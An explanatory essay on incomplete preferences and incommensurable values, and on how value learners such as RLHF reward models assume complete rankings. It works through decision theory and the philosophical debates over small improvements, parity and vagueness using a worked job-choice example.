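# Incomplete preferences and incommensurable values in value learning

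## What are incomplete preferences, and what does a value learner usually produce?

A person's preferences are incomplete when, for at least one pair of options, the person neither prefers one to the other nor regards the two as equally good. A value learner is a system that infers what people value from their choices, statements or feedback. It usually produces a single function that gives every option a number. Because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, the function ranks every pair of options, including pairs the person could not rank.

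### Preference relations

We write x ≽ y when a person finds x at least as good as y. The person strictly prefers x to y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. If both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold, the person is indifferent and finds x and y equally good. If neither holds, x and y are unranked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on this relation:

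- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Completeness: for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both).

Dropping the completeness requirement leaves a relation that is transitive and reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself). Mathematicians call this a preorder, and a plainer name is "partial ranking". It allows both ties and gaps, which are different.

Completeness seems more plausible for some options than for others. Most investors can compare two similar portfolios, but it is much less obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, which is the encyclopedia's example.

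Philosophers often call unranked options incommensurable. The word can also describe options that nobody can measure in the same unit, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. Here it means only that neither option is better and they are not equal. In this sense, incommensurability holds between options and not between the goals they serve, as Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. For example, income and free time differ in kind, yet people rank many jobs that offer different amounts of each.

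### Four jobs

Suppose someone is choosing a job and scores each one for income and free time. Job A pays well but leaves little free time (8, 3), and job B pays less but leaves more (4, 7). A+ is job A with slightly better pay (8.5, 3), and D is a compromise between A and B (6, 4.75). A job's overall score is w × income + (1 − w) × free time, where w is the weight on income. The person cares about income and free time roughly equally but has no exact weighting in mind, so w can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

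| Job | Income | Free time | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| D | 6 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 5.5 |

A+ beats A at every weight, by 0.2 at one end of the range and 0.3 at the other. The ranking of A and B depends on the weight. B leads by 0.8 when w is 0.4, they tie at 5.5 when w is 0.5, and A leads by 0.8 when w is 0.6.

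We can now count one job as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every weight in the range. Then A+ is better than A, while A and B are unranked. The scores are linear in w, so a job that leads at both ends of the range leads everywhere in between. The same check shows that the order of B and A+ also depends on w, as does the order of D and each of the other three jobs. Of the six possible pairs, only A+ and A are ranked.

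Two jobs can be ranked even when each is better on one count. A job at (7.5, 6) pays less than A but beats it for every allowed w, by 6.6 to 5.0 at the lowest w and 6.9 to 6.0 at the highest. Jobs are unranked only when the trade-off is close enough that their order depends on which allowed w is used.

### Utility functions and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A utility function u assigns numbers to options so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness is necessary because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so preferences that match a list of numbers must be complete. Numbers that put A+ above A would match that preference of the person in the example, but B would also need a number, and the person has no view about where B goes.

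Utilities of this sort represent only the order of preferences, so the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 2 and 300. To measure how much better one option is than another, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The procedure assumes completeness because it needs a point of indifference. A traveller with incomplete preferences might find only a range of probabilities for Cardiff, say from 0.6 to 0.8, over which neither offer is better and the two are not equally good.

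The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem makes the method general. It has four axioms about preferences over lotteries, including completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if y lies between x and z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged. A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. The only other functions that represent the same preferences in this way have the form a·u + b, with a positive, and differ from u only in their zero and unit.

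The theorem matters to people who build learning systems because it derives so much from four conditions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as giving the designer "license" to construct reward functions, then lists ways in which real feedback departs from its assumptions, including that measured preferences may not be comparable with each other. The theorem assumes completeness without justifying it. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) traces doubts about this axiom back to the 1947 edition by von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved the theorem. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) then developed a parallel theory that doesn't need the axiom.

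### From comparisons to a single reward

The best-known form of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one stage in training modern chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, and engineers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to those comparisons. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn a high reward, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behavior.

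Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the approach could work at scale. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the clip they preferred. Most comparisons took three to five seconds. Some tasks needed only about an hour of comparisons, and the system learned behaviours, such as a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward function.

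The link between clicks and rewards is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(x) is the reward of output x, then

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability, and equal rewards give 0.5. If the job scores were rewards, A would have a 69% chance of being preferred at w = 0.6, where it leads B by 0.8, and a 31% chance at w = 0.4, where it trails by 0.8. Adding ten to every reward would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on differences.

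Fitting the model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Engineers do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. For a language model, r is typically a small extra layer that takes the network's internal state at the end of a response and outputs one number, which has to combine qualities such as accuracy, kindness, brevity and caution.

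Two other methods make the same assumption. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward rewritten in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour instead of stated comparisons. It commonly assumes that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its expected utility, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula up to a scaling factor. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that all three methods take a reward or utility function to be a good model of human preferences.

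### Where completeness enters

The assumption that people can compare any two options often enters through the question they are asked. Anthropic's early work on RLHF used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint. Five-point scales usually have a "tie" in the middle, and Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, also offers one. But a tie means that the two answers are equally good, so someone who cannot compare them has no option to choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make this criticism in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*.

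A better questionnaire would not be enough to capture incomplete preferences. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors could mark one clip as better, mark the two as equally good, or report that they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left the pairs that contractors could not compare out of the database. The fitted reward function still gave both clips in those pairs a number, and so it still ranked them. Any real-valued function will do this, however careful the data collection. That is why Wang holds that a global reward function presupposes completeness.

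Revealed preference theory in economics defines a preference as a disposition to choose. Since a person facing a menu has to do something, their preferences are complete by definition. Most philosophers and decision theorists reject this definition. They treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and someone can choose without having made that judgement. The economists' definition is adequate for a designer who only wants to predict the next click, but if the system is meant to act on what people value, a click on job A is weak evidence that the person thought A better.

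Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the scalar reward, but they grant that reward functions are useful because they are compact. A bare list of comparisons takes up enormous space and gives little or no guidance about a situation that is not on the list. Any replacement for the scalar reward has to be as compact and give as much guidance about new situations.

### Three reasons for having no answer

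Suppose the person looks at jobs A and B and will not pick one. The jobs may simply be equal. Someone whose weight on income is exactly 0.5 scores both at 5.5, and has a definite view about them. A small raise would settle the matter, since A+ scores 5.75. (Whether a small improvement does tip the balance is a standard test for telling equal options from unranked ones.)

A ranking may also exist without the person or the learner knowing it. A person whose weight is 0.45 prefers B, by 5.65 to 5.25, but may not have realized this because they have never thought hard about what free evenings are worth. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences calls this kind of gap in a person's own view "uniquely resolvable", meaning that reflection or further information would close it in exactly one way. In other cases, the person knows the ranking but the learner has asked too few questions to find it.

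The remaining possibility is that there is no ranking to know. The person's values only narrow the weight to between 0.4 and 0.6. Further questions may produce further answers, but they will not uncover an existing preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that a person could close in several ways from gaps that nobody can close. It suggests the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda as a possible example of the second kind. The jobs are a milder case, because choosing any weight in the range closes every gap without contradiction. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that a rational person's incomplete preferences can be completed coherently.

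The table of scores cannot show which situation the person is in. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 might mean that the learner is uncertain about one true weight, or that the person's values contain no such weight. Good questions should shrink the range towards the true weight if there is one, but otherwise there is no single value for the range to approach. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* similarly distinguishes abstention, which comes from uncertainty, from incomparability, which comes from a conflict between objectives. Objectives cannot conflict when one option dominates the other, so if the person hesitates between A+ and A, which differ only in pay, the likely cause is inattention or poor information. Hesitation between A and B could come from either uncertainty or conflict.

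The standard pipeline loses these distinctions. If recorded choices between jobs A and B split evenly, and no other comparisons involve either job, the Bradley-Terry fit returns r(A) = r(B), whatever the reason for the split.

Some recorded choices reflect no judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research into "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who hold no opinion but reply anyway. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same question months apart gave almost random replies on several political issues. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from the annotation data they analysed, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

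They propose excluding or downweighting non-attitudes. That makes sense for someone who rates a routine greeting at random. But a person who has thought carefully about A and B, and finds them unranked, may also answer differently on different days. A learner could not distinguish these two people by their inconsistency alone.

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, deny that the last kind of gap exists. They think every pair of options has a correct ranking, and that hard choices are hard only because people don't know it. Wang describes this as a minority position and rejects it. If epistemicism is right, the person choosing between A and B has a true weight, and a value learner only needs a better estimate of it.

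## Why think that some options cannot be ranked?

People hesitate between options for several reasons, so hesitation alone does not show that the options can't be ranked. Philosophers who believe some options can't be ranked usually rely on the small-improvement argument. They take two options that seem evenly matched, make one slightly better, and see whether that settles the choice. If it doesn't, the two were not equal to begin with.

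### Sartre's student and the jobs

Sartre's *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946) describes a student who came to see him during the war. The student's brother had died in 1940, his father had gone off as a collaborator, and he lived alone with his mother. He could leave to fight with the Free French, or stay and help his mother to live.

Sartre used the case to illustrate "abandonment", the absence of any outside sign that could settle the decision for us. The small-improvement argument assumes much less. Suppose the student thinks hard and judges that leaving is neither better nor worse than staying. A friend then finds him a slightly safer route to England. The new route is better than the original one, but it would be odd if this improvement settled whether to leave his mother. If leaving and staying were exactly equal, the improvement would settle the choice, because anything better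 than one of two equal options is also better than the other.

Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets out the general form, which comes to this:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good either, which leaves them unranked.

Every comparison has to use the same standard, which Chang calls the "covering consideration". If the student were judging what he ought to do, and the improvement were a gift of money with no bearing on that, "better" would mean different things in different comparisons.

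The jobs from the earlier example fit the pattern, since A+ beats A at every allowed weight but neither is ranked against B. Job A's income score, now 8, would have to rise to 10 for A to beat B outright, or fall to about 6.7 for B to beat A outright. The two jobs are unranked at every score in between, whereas an exact tie holds at only one score.

Leonard Savage used something like this idea in 1954, before it had its name, as a behavioural test for telling preference from indifference. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa described a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, and also between her virtue and $1,500, although she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. He concluded that the alternatives were "incomparable" (quoted in Raleigh, *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*). Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) supplied the best-known case, a choice between careers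 as a lawyer and a clarinettist. In Chang's version, from her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, ten dollars more in salary does not make the clarinettist's career the better one.

### The step that depends on transitivity

The fourth line of the argument relies on the meaning of "equal" and on the assumption that rankings are transitive across equally good options. If A and B are equally good, then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B by transitivity. If B were also at least as good as A+, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, again by transitivity, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is better than A. So A+ is strictly better than B.

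Chang gets the same result from a principle that equally good items can stand in for each other in any comparison. Messerli and Reuter, philosophers who have also tested such cases on people, thought ordinary logic was enough to get it. Raleigh replies that logic lets us substitute x for y only when they are the same thing, and two equally good jobs are still different jobs, so the argument needs some form of transitivity.

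The three judgements about A, A+ and B can also be used to argue against transitivity. If we assume completeness, A and B must be equal, since neither is better. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so transitivity fails. Raleigh concludes that the small-improvement argument is a "red herring". It shows that the three judgements, completeness and transitivity cannot all be true, but it gives no reason to reject completeness in particular.

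This is right as a point of logic. There are independent reasons to prefer transitivity, but they are not decisive. Raleigh admits to a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice than completeness, and quotes Aumann's remark that completeness, unlike the other axioms, is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". The standard defence of transitivity is that a trader could drain money from anyone whose preferences violate it, but this argument assumes completeness.

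The reverse argument is of little use to a designer who wants a single utility function, though. The ordering of numbers is both transitive and complete, so no utility function matches the preferences of a person who truly holds all three judgements, whichever axiom those preferences violate. To keep the single function, the designer has to reject one of the judgements.

According to Boot, Raz called the small-improvement pattern a "failure of transitivity". A+ is neither better nor worse than B, and B is neither better nor worse than A, yet A+ is better than A. The relation that fails to be transitive is "neither better nor worse than", and on Raz's view this is how we can tell that it does not always mean "equal to".

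### Values without a common unit

The lack of a shared unit between two values does not show that options involving them cannot be ranked. Nobody can say how many units of patriotism a mother's happiness is worth, but it does not follow that nobody can compare leaving with staying. The word "incommensurable" encourages this mistake. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves that word for values that share no unit of measurement, and calls options "incomparable" when no comparison between them holds. Raz used the two words interchangeably.

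The term "incommensurable" comes from the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, even though the diagonal is clearly longer. Values can also be ranked without a common unit. Chang observes that no unit measures both apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but that the achievement plainly contributes more to a person's well-being.

Her 1997 introduction turns the observation into a general objection. She calls an exceptionally fine example of a value "notable" and an exceptionally poor one "nominal". Mozart and Michelangelo are notable for creativity, while Talentlessi, an invented and very bad painter, is nominal. Mozart is certainly more creative than Talentlessi, even though Mozart's creativity is musical and Talentlessi's is visual. Mozart and Michelangelo differ in the same way, so that difference cannot be what would make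 them incomparable.

Suppose another job has an income score of 4.1 and a free-time score of 1. It scores 0.1 points higher than job B on income and 6 points lower on free time, so it beats B only if income makes up more than 98% of the overall score. A person doesn't need a precise exchange rate between money and time to reject it, just a rough sense that free time counts for something.

Having only one value would not guarantee a complete ranking either. Chang, following John Stuart Mill, points out that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. The long, lazy pleasure of lying in the sun and the sharp pleasure of hearing good news might be impossible to rank even if pleasure were all that mattered.

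### Why Berlin and Raz expected gaps

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that don't reduce to a single one. If pluralism doesn't entail that some options cannot be ranked, why do pluralists so often believe that some can't?

Isaiah Berlin began from the idea that some fundamental values cannot all be fully realised together. Justice may require punishing someone when mercy would mean forgiving them, and learning the truth about a spouse may destroy a person's happiness. Chang notes that Berlin called such values "incommensurable", by which he meant incompatible. Berlin concluded that a political ideology built around one fundamental value will sacrifice the others. Incompatibility explains why people face hard trade-offs, though some of these have a best answer. But without a master value that fixes how much the others count against each other, nothing guarantees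 that every trade-off has a best answer, so gaps in the ranking are likely. This does not prove that any particular pair of options is unranked.

Raz began from ordinary choice. *Beyond Rationalism* (Bridges, 2023) describes his "basic belief" that, in normal circumstances, a person finds that reasons support several options and support none of them more than the rest. Exact ties would explain this poorly, because the smallest improvement to any one option would break the tie, and everyday choices are not so evenly balanced. If Raz is right about how common this situation is, unranked options should be common too.

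Raz also thought that some relationships depend on refusing to compare them with things like money. Someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month will typically be indignant. For Raz, judging that companionship and money are incommensurable is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He did not think that companionship was worth more than money, because then anyone who chose money would be acting against reason.

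Chang's reply is persuasive. If friendship and money were incomparable, neither would be better, and people should be equally unwilling to trade in either direction. But a person who would never sell a friend might gladly pay to gain one. Chang takes this asymmetry as a sign that friendship is "emphatically" better. So someone who refuses to compare two options may still rank them very firmly, and a value learner that recorded every such refusal as a missing preference would miss that ranking.

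The pain of a choice can similarly mislead. James Griffin warned against mistaking irreplaceability for incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with someone who clearly prefers vanilla but may still miss the chocolate they gave up. Sartre's student would lose something irreplaceable whichever way he chose, even if one choice were better, so his distress is weak evidence that his options cannot be ranked. The better evidence is that he would remain undecided if the journey were slightly safer.

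### Are people only ignorant of the ranking?

Epistemicists accept that a small improvement to one option often fails to settle a choice, and they attribute this to the chooser's ignorance. Someone who doesn't know whether A or B is better, or by how much, has no reason to expect that a small improvement to A will put it ahead.

Donald Regan objected to Raz that the options in these examples are always very different from each other, which is when comparisons are hard to get right. A rational person should therefore report uncertainty, and has no grounds for claiming that neither option is better. Forrester (2022) likewise holds that limits on what we know can make comparable things look incommensurable. The argument that some options cannot be ranked requires people to judge that A+ is not better, but hesitation alone is evidence only that they have not judged it to be better.

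Chang's best reply concerns cases where the person choosing is the authority. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but they still find neither dessert tastier. Beyond a margin of error, there is no hidden fact about which dessert tastes better to them now. If the improvement from the cream falls within that margin, they can add more. Some weightier comparisons have the same structure, such as whether a week of severe pain hurts more than a year of moderate headaches.

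The reply is less convincing for careers, where people can misjudge what they will come to care about, and for Sartre's student, who has no special authority over what he owes his mother. For such cases Chang appeals to careful deliberation. She imagines a hiring committee comparing Eunice, a metaphysician, with Janice, a moral philosopher. The members read all the written work, gather opinions from across the country and discuss the candidates at length, then conclude that neither is more talented. Their effort is evidence for that conclusion, but an epistemicist has to treat it and a great many similar judgements as mistakes. This is a serious objection to epistemicism but not a decisive one, since even long deliberation may miss a small difference.

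Chang also points out that completeness covers every pair, so one exception is enough to refute it. Among all the pairs of careers, it seems possible that at least one fits the pattern, even if nobody could tell which. This argument may show philosophers that a complete ranking is wrong somewhere, but it is less useful to engineers, because a value learner has to identify where the ranking is wrong.

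Some critics of gaps argue from language instead. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue from how comparatives work that, of any two things, one must be at least as good as the other. John Broome had earlier thought the linguistic evidence supported transitivity but not completeness, so it has not settled the dispute.

### How secure are the judgements together?

Gustafsson and Espinoza doubted that anyone should accept all the premises of the small-improvement argument together. They claimed that its two main premises conflict. Carlson answered in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that modifying one premise removes the conflict.

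A more general worry is that the conclusion depends on the argument's first three lines all being true. A person who is 90% confident in each line could be only 70% confident that all three are true. The judgements about A+ are also in tension, because the bigger the improvement, the surer we can be that A+ beats A, and the less sure that it fails to beat B.

The argument is therefore strongest when an improvement can be much larger than the smallest noticeable one without settling the choice. Job A's income score, for example, could rise from 8 to almost 10 without making A better than B. Between two nearly identical flats, a barely noticeable improvement might settle the choice. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* pursues this idea and considers versions of the argument in which even a huge improvement leaves the choice open. Chang answers that deciding what to do requires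 only "practical certainty", which falls short of knowledge, though more serious choices call for more confidence. Someone can be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen lights to keep walking to work, and they can be sure enough to act in the same way that neither of two options is better.

### Could equality be imprecise?

Derek Parfit accepted the judgements but resisted the conclusion that no positive relation holds between the options. In his example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but it does not follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist. Parfit later called the First Poet and the Novelist "imprecisely equal". Unlike the epistemicists, he thought the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts.

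Imprecise equality allows a kind of comparison, but a single utility function cannot represent it. If the First Poet and the Novelist both score 7 and the Second Poet scores 7.1, the Second Poet must rank above the Novelist, whereas imprecise equality still holds after a small improvement. Imprecisely equal options therefore count as unranked in the sense used here.

Chang also thinks that such options stand in a positive relation, which she calls parity, and she doubts that any options are truly incomparable. Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". On both views, giving each option a single number misdescribes some pairs, but the views differ on what the learner should record instead.

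## If neither option is better and they are not equal, how are they related?

The small-improvement argument's conclusion is that job A is not better than job B, not worse and not equally good. This leaves open how the two jobs do compare. Philosophers have given four main answers: no comparison holds, a fourth relation holds, "better" is too vague to settle the matter, or more than one ranking is permissible. Each answer calls for a different kind of output from a value learner.

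### A gap

The simplest answer is Raz's, that two options cannot be compared if neither is better and they are not of equal value. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the contemporary notion of incommensurability to his definition. On Raz's view, if someone knew everything about the pay and hours of jobs A and B, there would be no further fact about how good one is compared with the other.

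Chang thinks Raz moved too quickly from the claim that neither of two items is better and they are not equally good to the claim that they cannot be compared. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) separates positive relations, such as "better than", from negative ones, such as "not worse than", which describe only how two items are not related. Two items are incomparable when only negative relations hold between them. This leaves open whether "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only basic positive relations. Chang imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse", and who therefore calls equally good items incomparable. That person has overlooked equality, and Chang suspects that Raz similarly overlooked a fourth relation.

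### Parity and the chain of sculptors

Chang's main argument for a fourth relation returns to Mozart and Michelangelo. She assumes that neither is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a long line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is just like the one before except for being slightly worse in a single respect of creativity, and the line ends with the hopeless Talentlessi, who this time is a sculptor. The "chaining argument" runs back up the line:

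1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is plainly more creative.
2. If two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
3. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and eventually with Michelangelo.
4. Since Mozart is neither better than Michelangelo, nor worse, nor equally good, some other positive relation must hold between them.

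Chang calls this relation parity. According to Andersson and Herlitz, she describes it as a difference in value that has a size but favours neither item. Equally good items have a difference of zero.

The same argument applies to the jobs. Job B is better than A if A's income score is cut to 6.6, but not if it is cut only to 6.7. If unranked jobs were incomparable, a tenth of a point of income would decide whether the jobs could be compared at all. Chang finds this hard to believe. She would say that as A's score rises from 6.6 to 6.7, B goes from being better than A to being on a par with it.

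Chang accepts that step 2 has exceptions. Suppose we refuse to weigh one person's well-being against another's, and call one outcome better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but adding one point to the first person's score in the second outcome makes it (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). She therefore limits step 2 to cases where a gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another.

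The jobs seem to qualify, since more pay can make up for less free time. But we ranked them by requiring one job to score at least as high at every allowed weight, and that rule is close to the one in Chang's exception. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, the two rules would be the same. Someone who thinks that one job being better is just a matter of agreement across the weights has no reason to accept step 2.

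A definition of parity also has to exclude pairs that are easy to rank. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) models values as vectors, with one number for each respect, and counts two items as on a par when each is better in some respects. This is too broad for our purposes, because it would put job A on a par with the job that scores 7.5 for income and 6 for free time, even though that job beats A at every allowed weight.

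### The sorites objection

Step 2 looks like a premise of the sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so by repetition a single grain should make a heap. The premise about removing a grain seems true only because "heap" is vague. If "comparable" is vague too, each step along the line of sculptors could seem to preserve comparability even though comparability ends somewhere before Michelangelo.

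Chang replies that an argument can have this form and still be sound. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so a million is a natural number. The question is whether "comparable" is vague. She observes that vague words such as "bald" apply in degrees, whereas two things seem to be either comparable or not. She grants that this may not be decisive, and Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that her defence fails and that the argument does rely on vagueness.

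The job example supports Elson. Comparability stops sharply, at an income score of about 6.67, only because we gave the range of weights sharp ends at 0.4 and 0.6. A real person's range would have vague ends, so for some versions of job A it would be unclear whether job B was better outright. "Comparable" can have borderline cases like these even if no pair of options is ever more comparable than another.

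Andersson raised a different worry in *Parity and Comparability*. As Chang reports it, any difference can be broken down into small differences in single respects, so step 2 already assumes that the items are comparable. Chang answers that incomparable items also differ in ways we could break down like this, and that she claims step 2 only for certain cases. She asks readers to decide which cases those are by using their own judgement about examples like Mozart and Michelangelo. The chaining argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who already believes in gaps.

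### Is "better" only vague?

John Broome thinks that neither gaps nor parity exists. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he compares a reddish orange with a series of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and colours near the purple end are definitely not. For some colours in between, "redder than the orange" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Broome holds that hard choices are borderline cases of "better" in the same way.

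He uses supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness. A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings, and a sentence is definitely true when it is true on all of them. For the jobs, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is a sharpening of "better job". "A is better than B" is true at 0.6 and false at 0.4, so it is indeterminate. At every weight, either one job is better or the two are equal. So it is definitely true that A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A, even though neither half of that sentence is definitely true. Completeness holds on this view, but it is indeterminate which complete ranking is correct.

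Raz and Chang both need something stronger. They need it to be definitely false that A is better, definitely false that B is better, and definitely false that the two are equal. Broome tried to rule this out with what he called the collapsing principle, which in the case of "better" comes to this:

> Suppose it is definitely false that x is better than y, but not definitely false that y is better than x. Then y is definitely better than x.

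The idea is that if there is some case for calling y better and none for calling x better, that should be enough to make y better.

To see how the principle rules out a fourth relation, suppose that jobs A and B are definitely on a par, and that B is gradually improved until it is definitely better than A. Because "better" is vague, this change has no sharp point, so some improved version, B*, is a borderline case of being better than A. A is definitely not better than B*, since it was not better than even the original B. But it is not definitely false that B* is better than A. The principle then implies that B* is definitely better than A, which contradicts its being a borderline case. A zone of parity with vague edges is therefore impossible. The same reasoning rules out a zone of gaps with vague edges, and Broome takes it as obvious that "better" has vague edges.

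The principle is false. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* gives a counterexample that Broome now accepts. For holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any that isn't large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.

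Carlson had already argued in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) that the principle was dubious. A weaker version, on which y is definitely either better than x or equally good, withstands Elson's example and would still rule out a fourth relation. Broome does not rely on it, because he sees no independent reason to believe it.

Broome now puts more weight on how the case for leaving seems to grow steadily stronger as the route to Britain gets safer for Sartre's student. Vagueness can explain this, since leaving comes out ahead on more and more sharpenings. Within a zone of parity or gaps, however, every version of leaving has the same status, because each is definitely neither better nor worse than staying. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive, because the gradation might have some other source.

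### Can a coin settle a hard case?

Chang replies to the vagueness view by comparing what happens when we settle cases arbitrarily. Suppose Herbert is borderline bald, and a sorting game requires Jack to put him in either the "bald" or the "not bald" pile. Jack may as well flip a coin. If Jill's coin lands the other way, they have nothing to argue about. But if Jack flips a coin to decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, the question stays open, and he and Jill can have a real disagreement about it. Chang calls what is left over after the arbitrary choice "resolutional remainder".

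A designer who sets the weight on income at 0.55 makes job A better, by 5.75 to 5.35. If the jobs were a borderline case like Herbert, this would only make the word "better" more precise, and nobody could object that the designer had chosen the wrong weight. On Chang's view, the designer has taken a side on how much free time matters in someone's life, and an arbitrary choice of weight cannot show which side is right.

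In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends the vagueness view without using the collapsing principle, and argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of hard choices. In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang answers that people who trade off the parts of justice differently hold rival views about justice, rather than just using the word differently. This seems right about justice and careers, and it counts against treating "better job" exactly like "bald", but it doesn't establish parity. Chang herself allows that a kind of vagueness could have borderline cases that always remain open to argument, although she thinks its defenders would have to explain it.

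### Several permissible rankings

Wlodek Rabinowicz starts from people's attitudes. On the "fitting-attitude" analysis of value, something is good if it is fitting to favour it, and one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, applies this to hard cases by considering all the preference orderings that a person could permissibly have. The definitions are:

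- x is better than y if every permissible ordering puts x above y.
- x and y are equally good if every permissible ordering puts them level.
- x and y are on a par if some permissible ordering puts x above y and another puts y above x.
- x and y are incomparable if every permissible ordering leaves a gap between them.

A person can have four possible attitudes to a pair of options, x and y: preferring x, preferring y, being indifferent, and having no ranking. Any combination of these could be permissible as long as at least one is, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible value relations. Four of the fifteen count as parity because they permit both preferences. They differ only in whether they also permit indifference, having no ranking, both, or neither.

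For the jobs, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a permissible ordering. Someone who uses 0.58 and prefers A makes no mistake, and neither does someone who uses 0.42 and prefers B, so the jobs are on a par. A slightly higher salary for A need not change this. At a weight of 0.45, B still beats A+ by about 5.65 to 5.48, so preferring B is still permissible.

One objection is that preferring job A seems to involve thinking it better. If it does, nobody who knows the jobs are on a par could prefer either. Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value relations revisited*, responds to objections to his model by reinterpreting preference as favouring one thing more than another. A person could then favour job A more while accepting that someone else may reasonably favour B. That seems a natural description of many career choices, but less so when the person thinks morality requires an answer.

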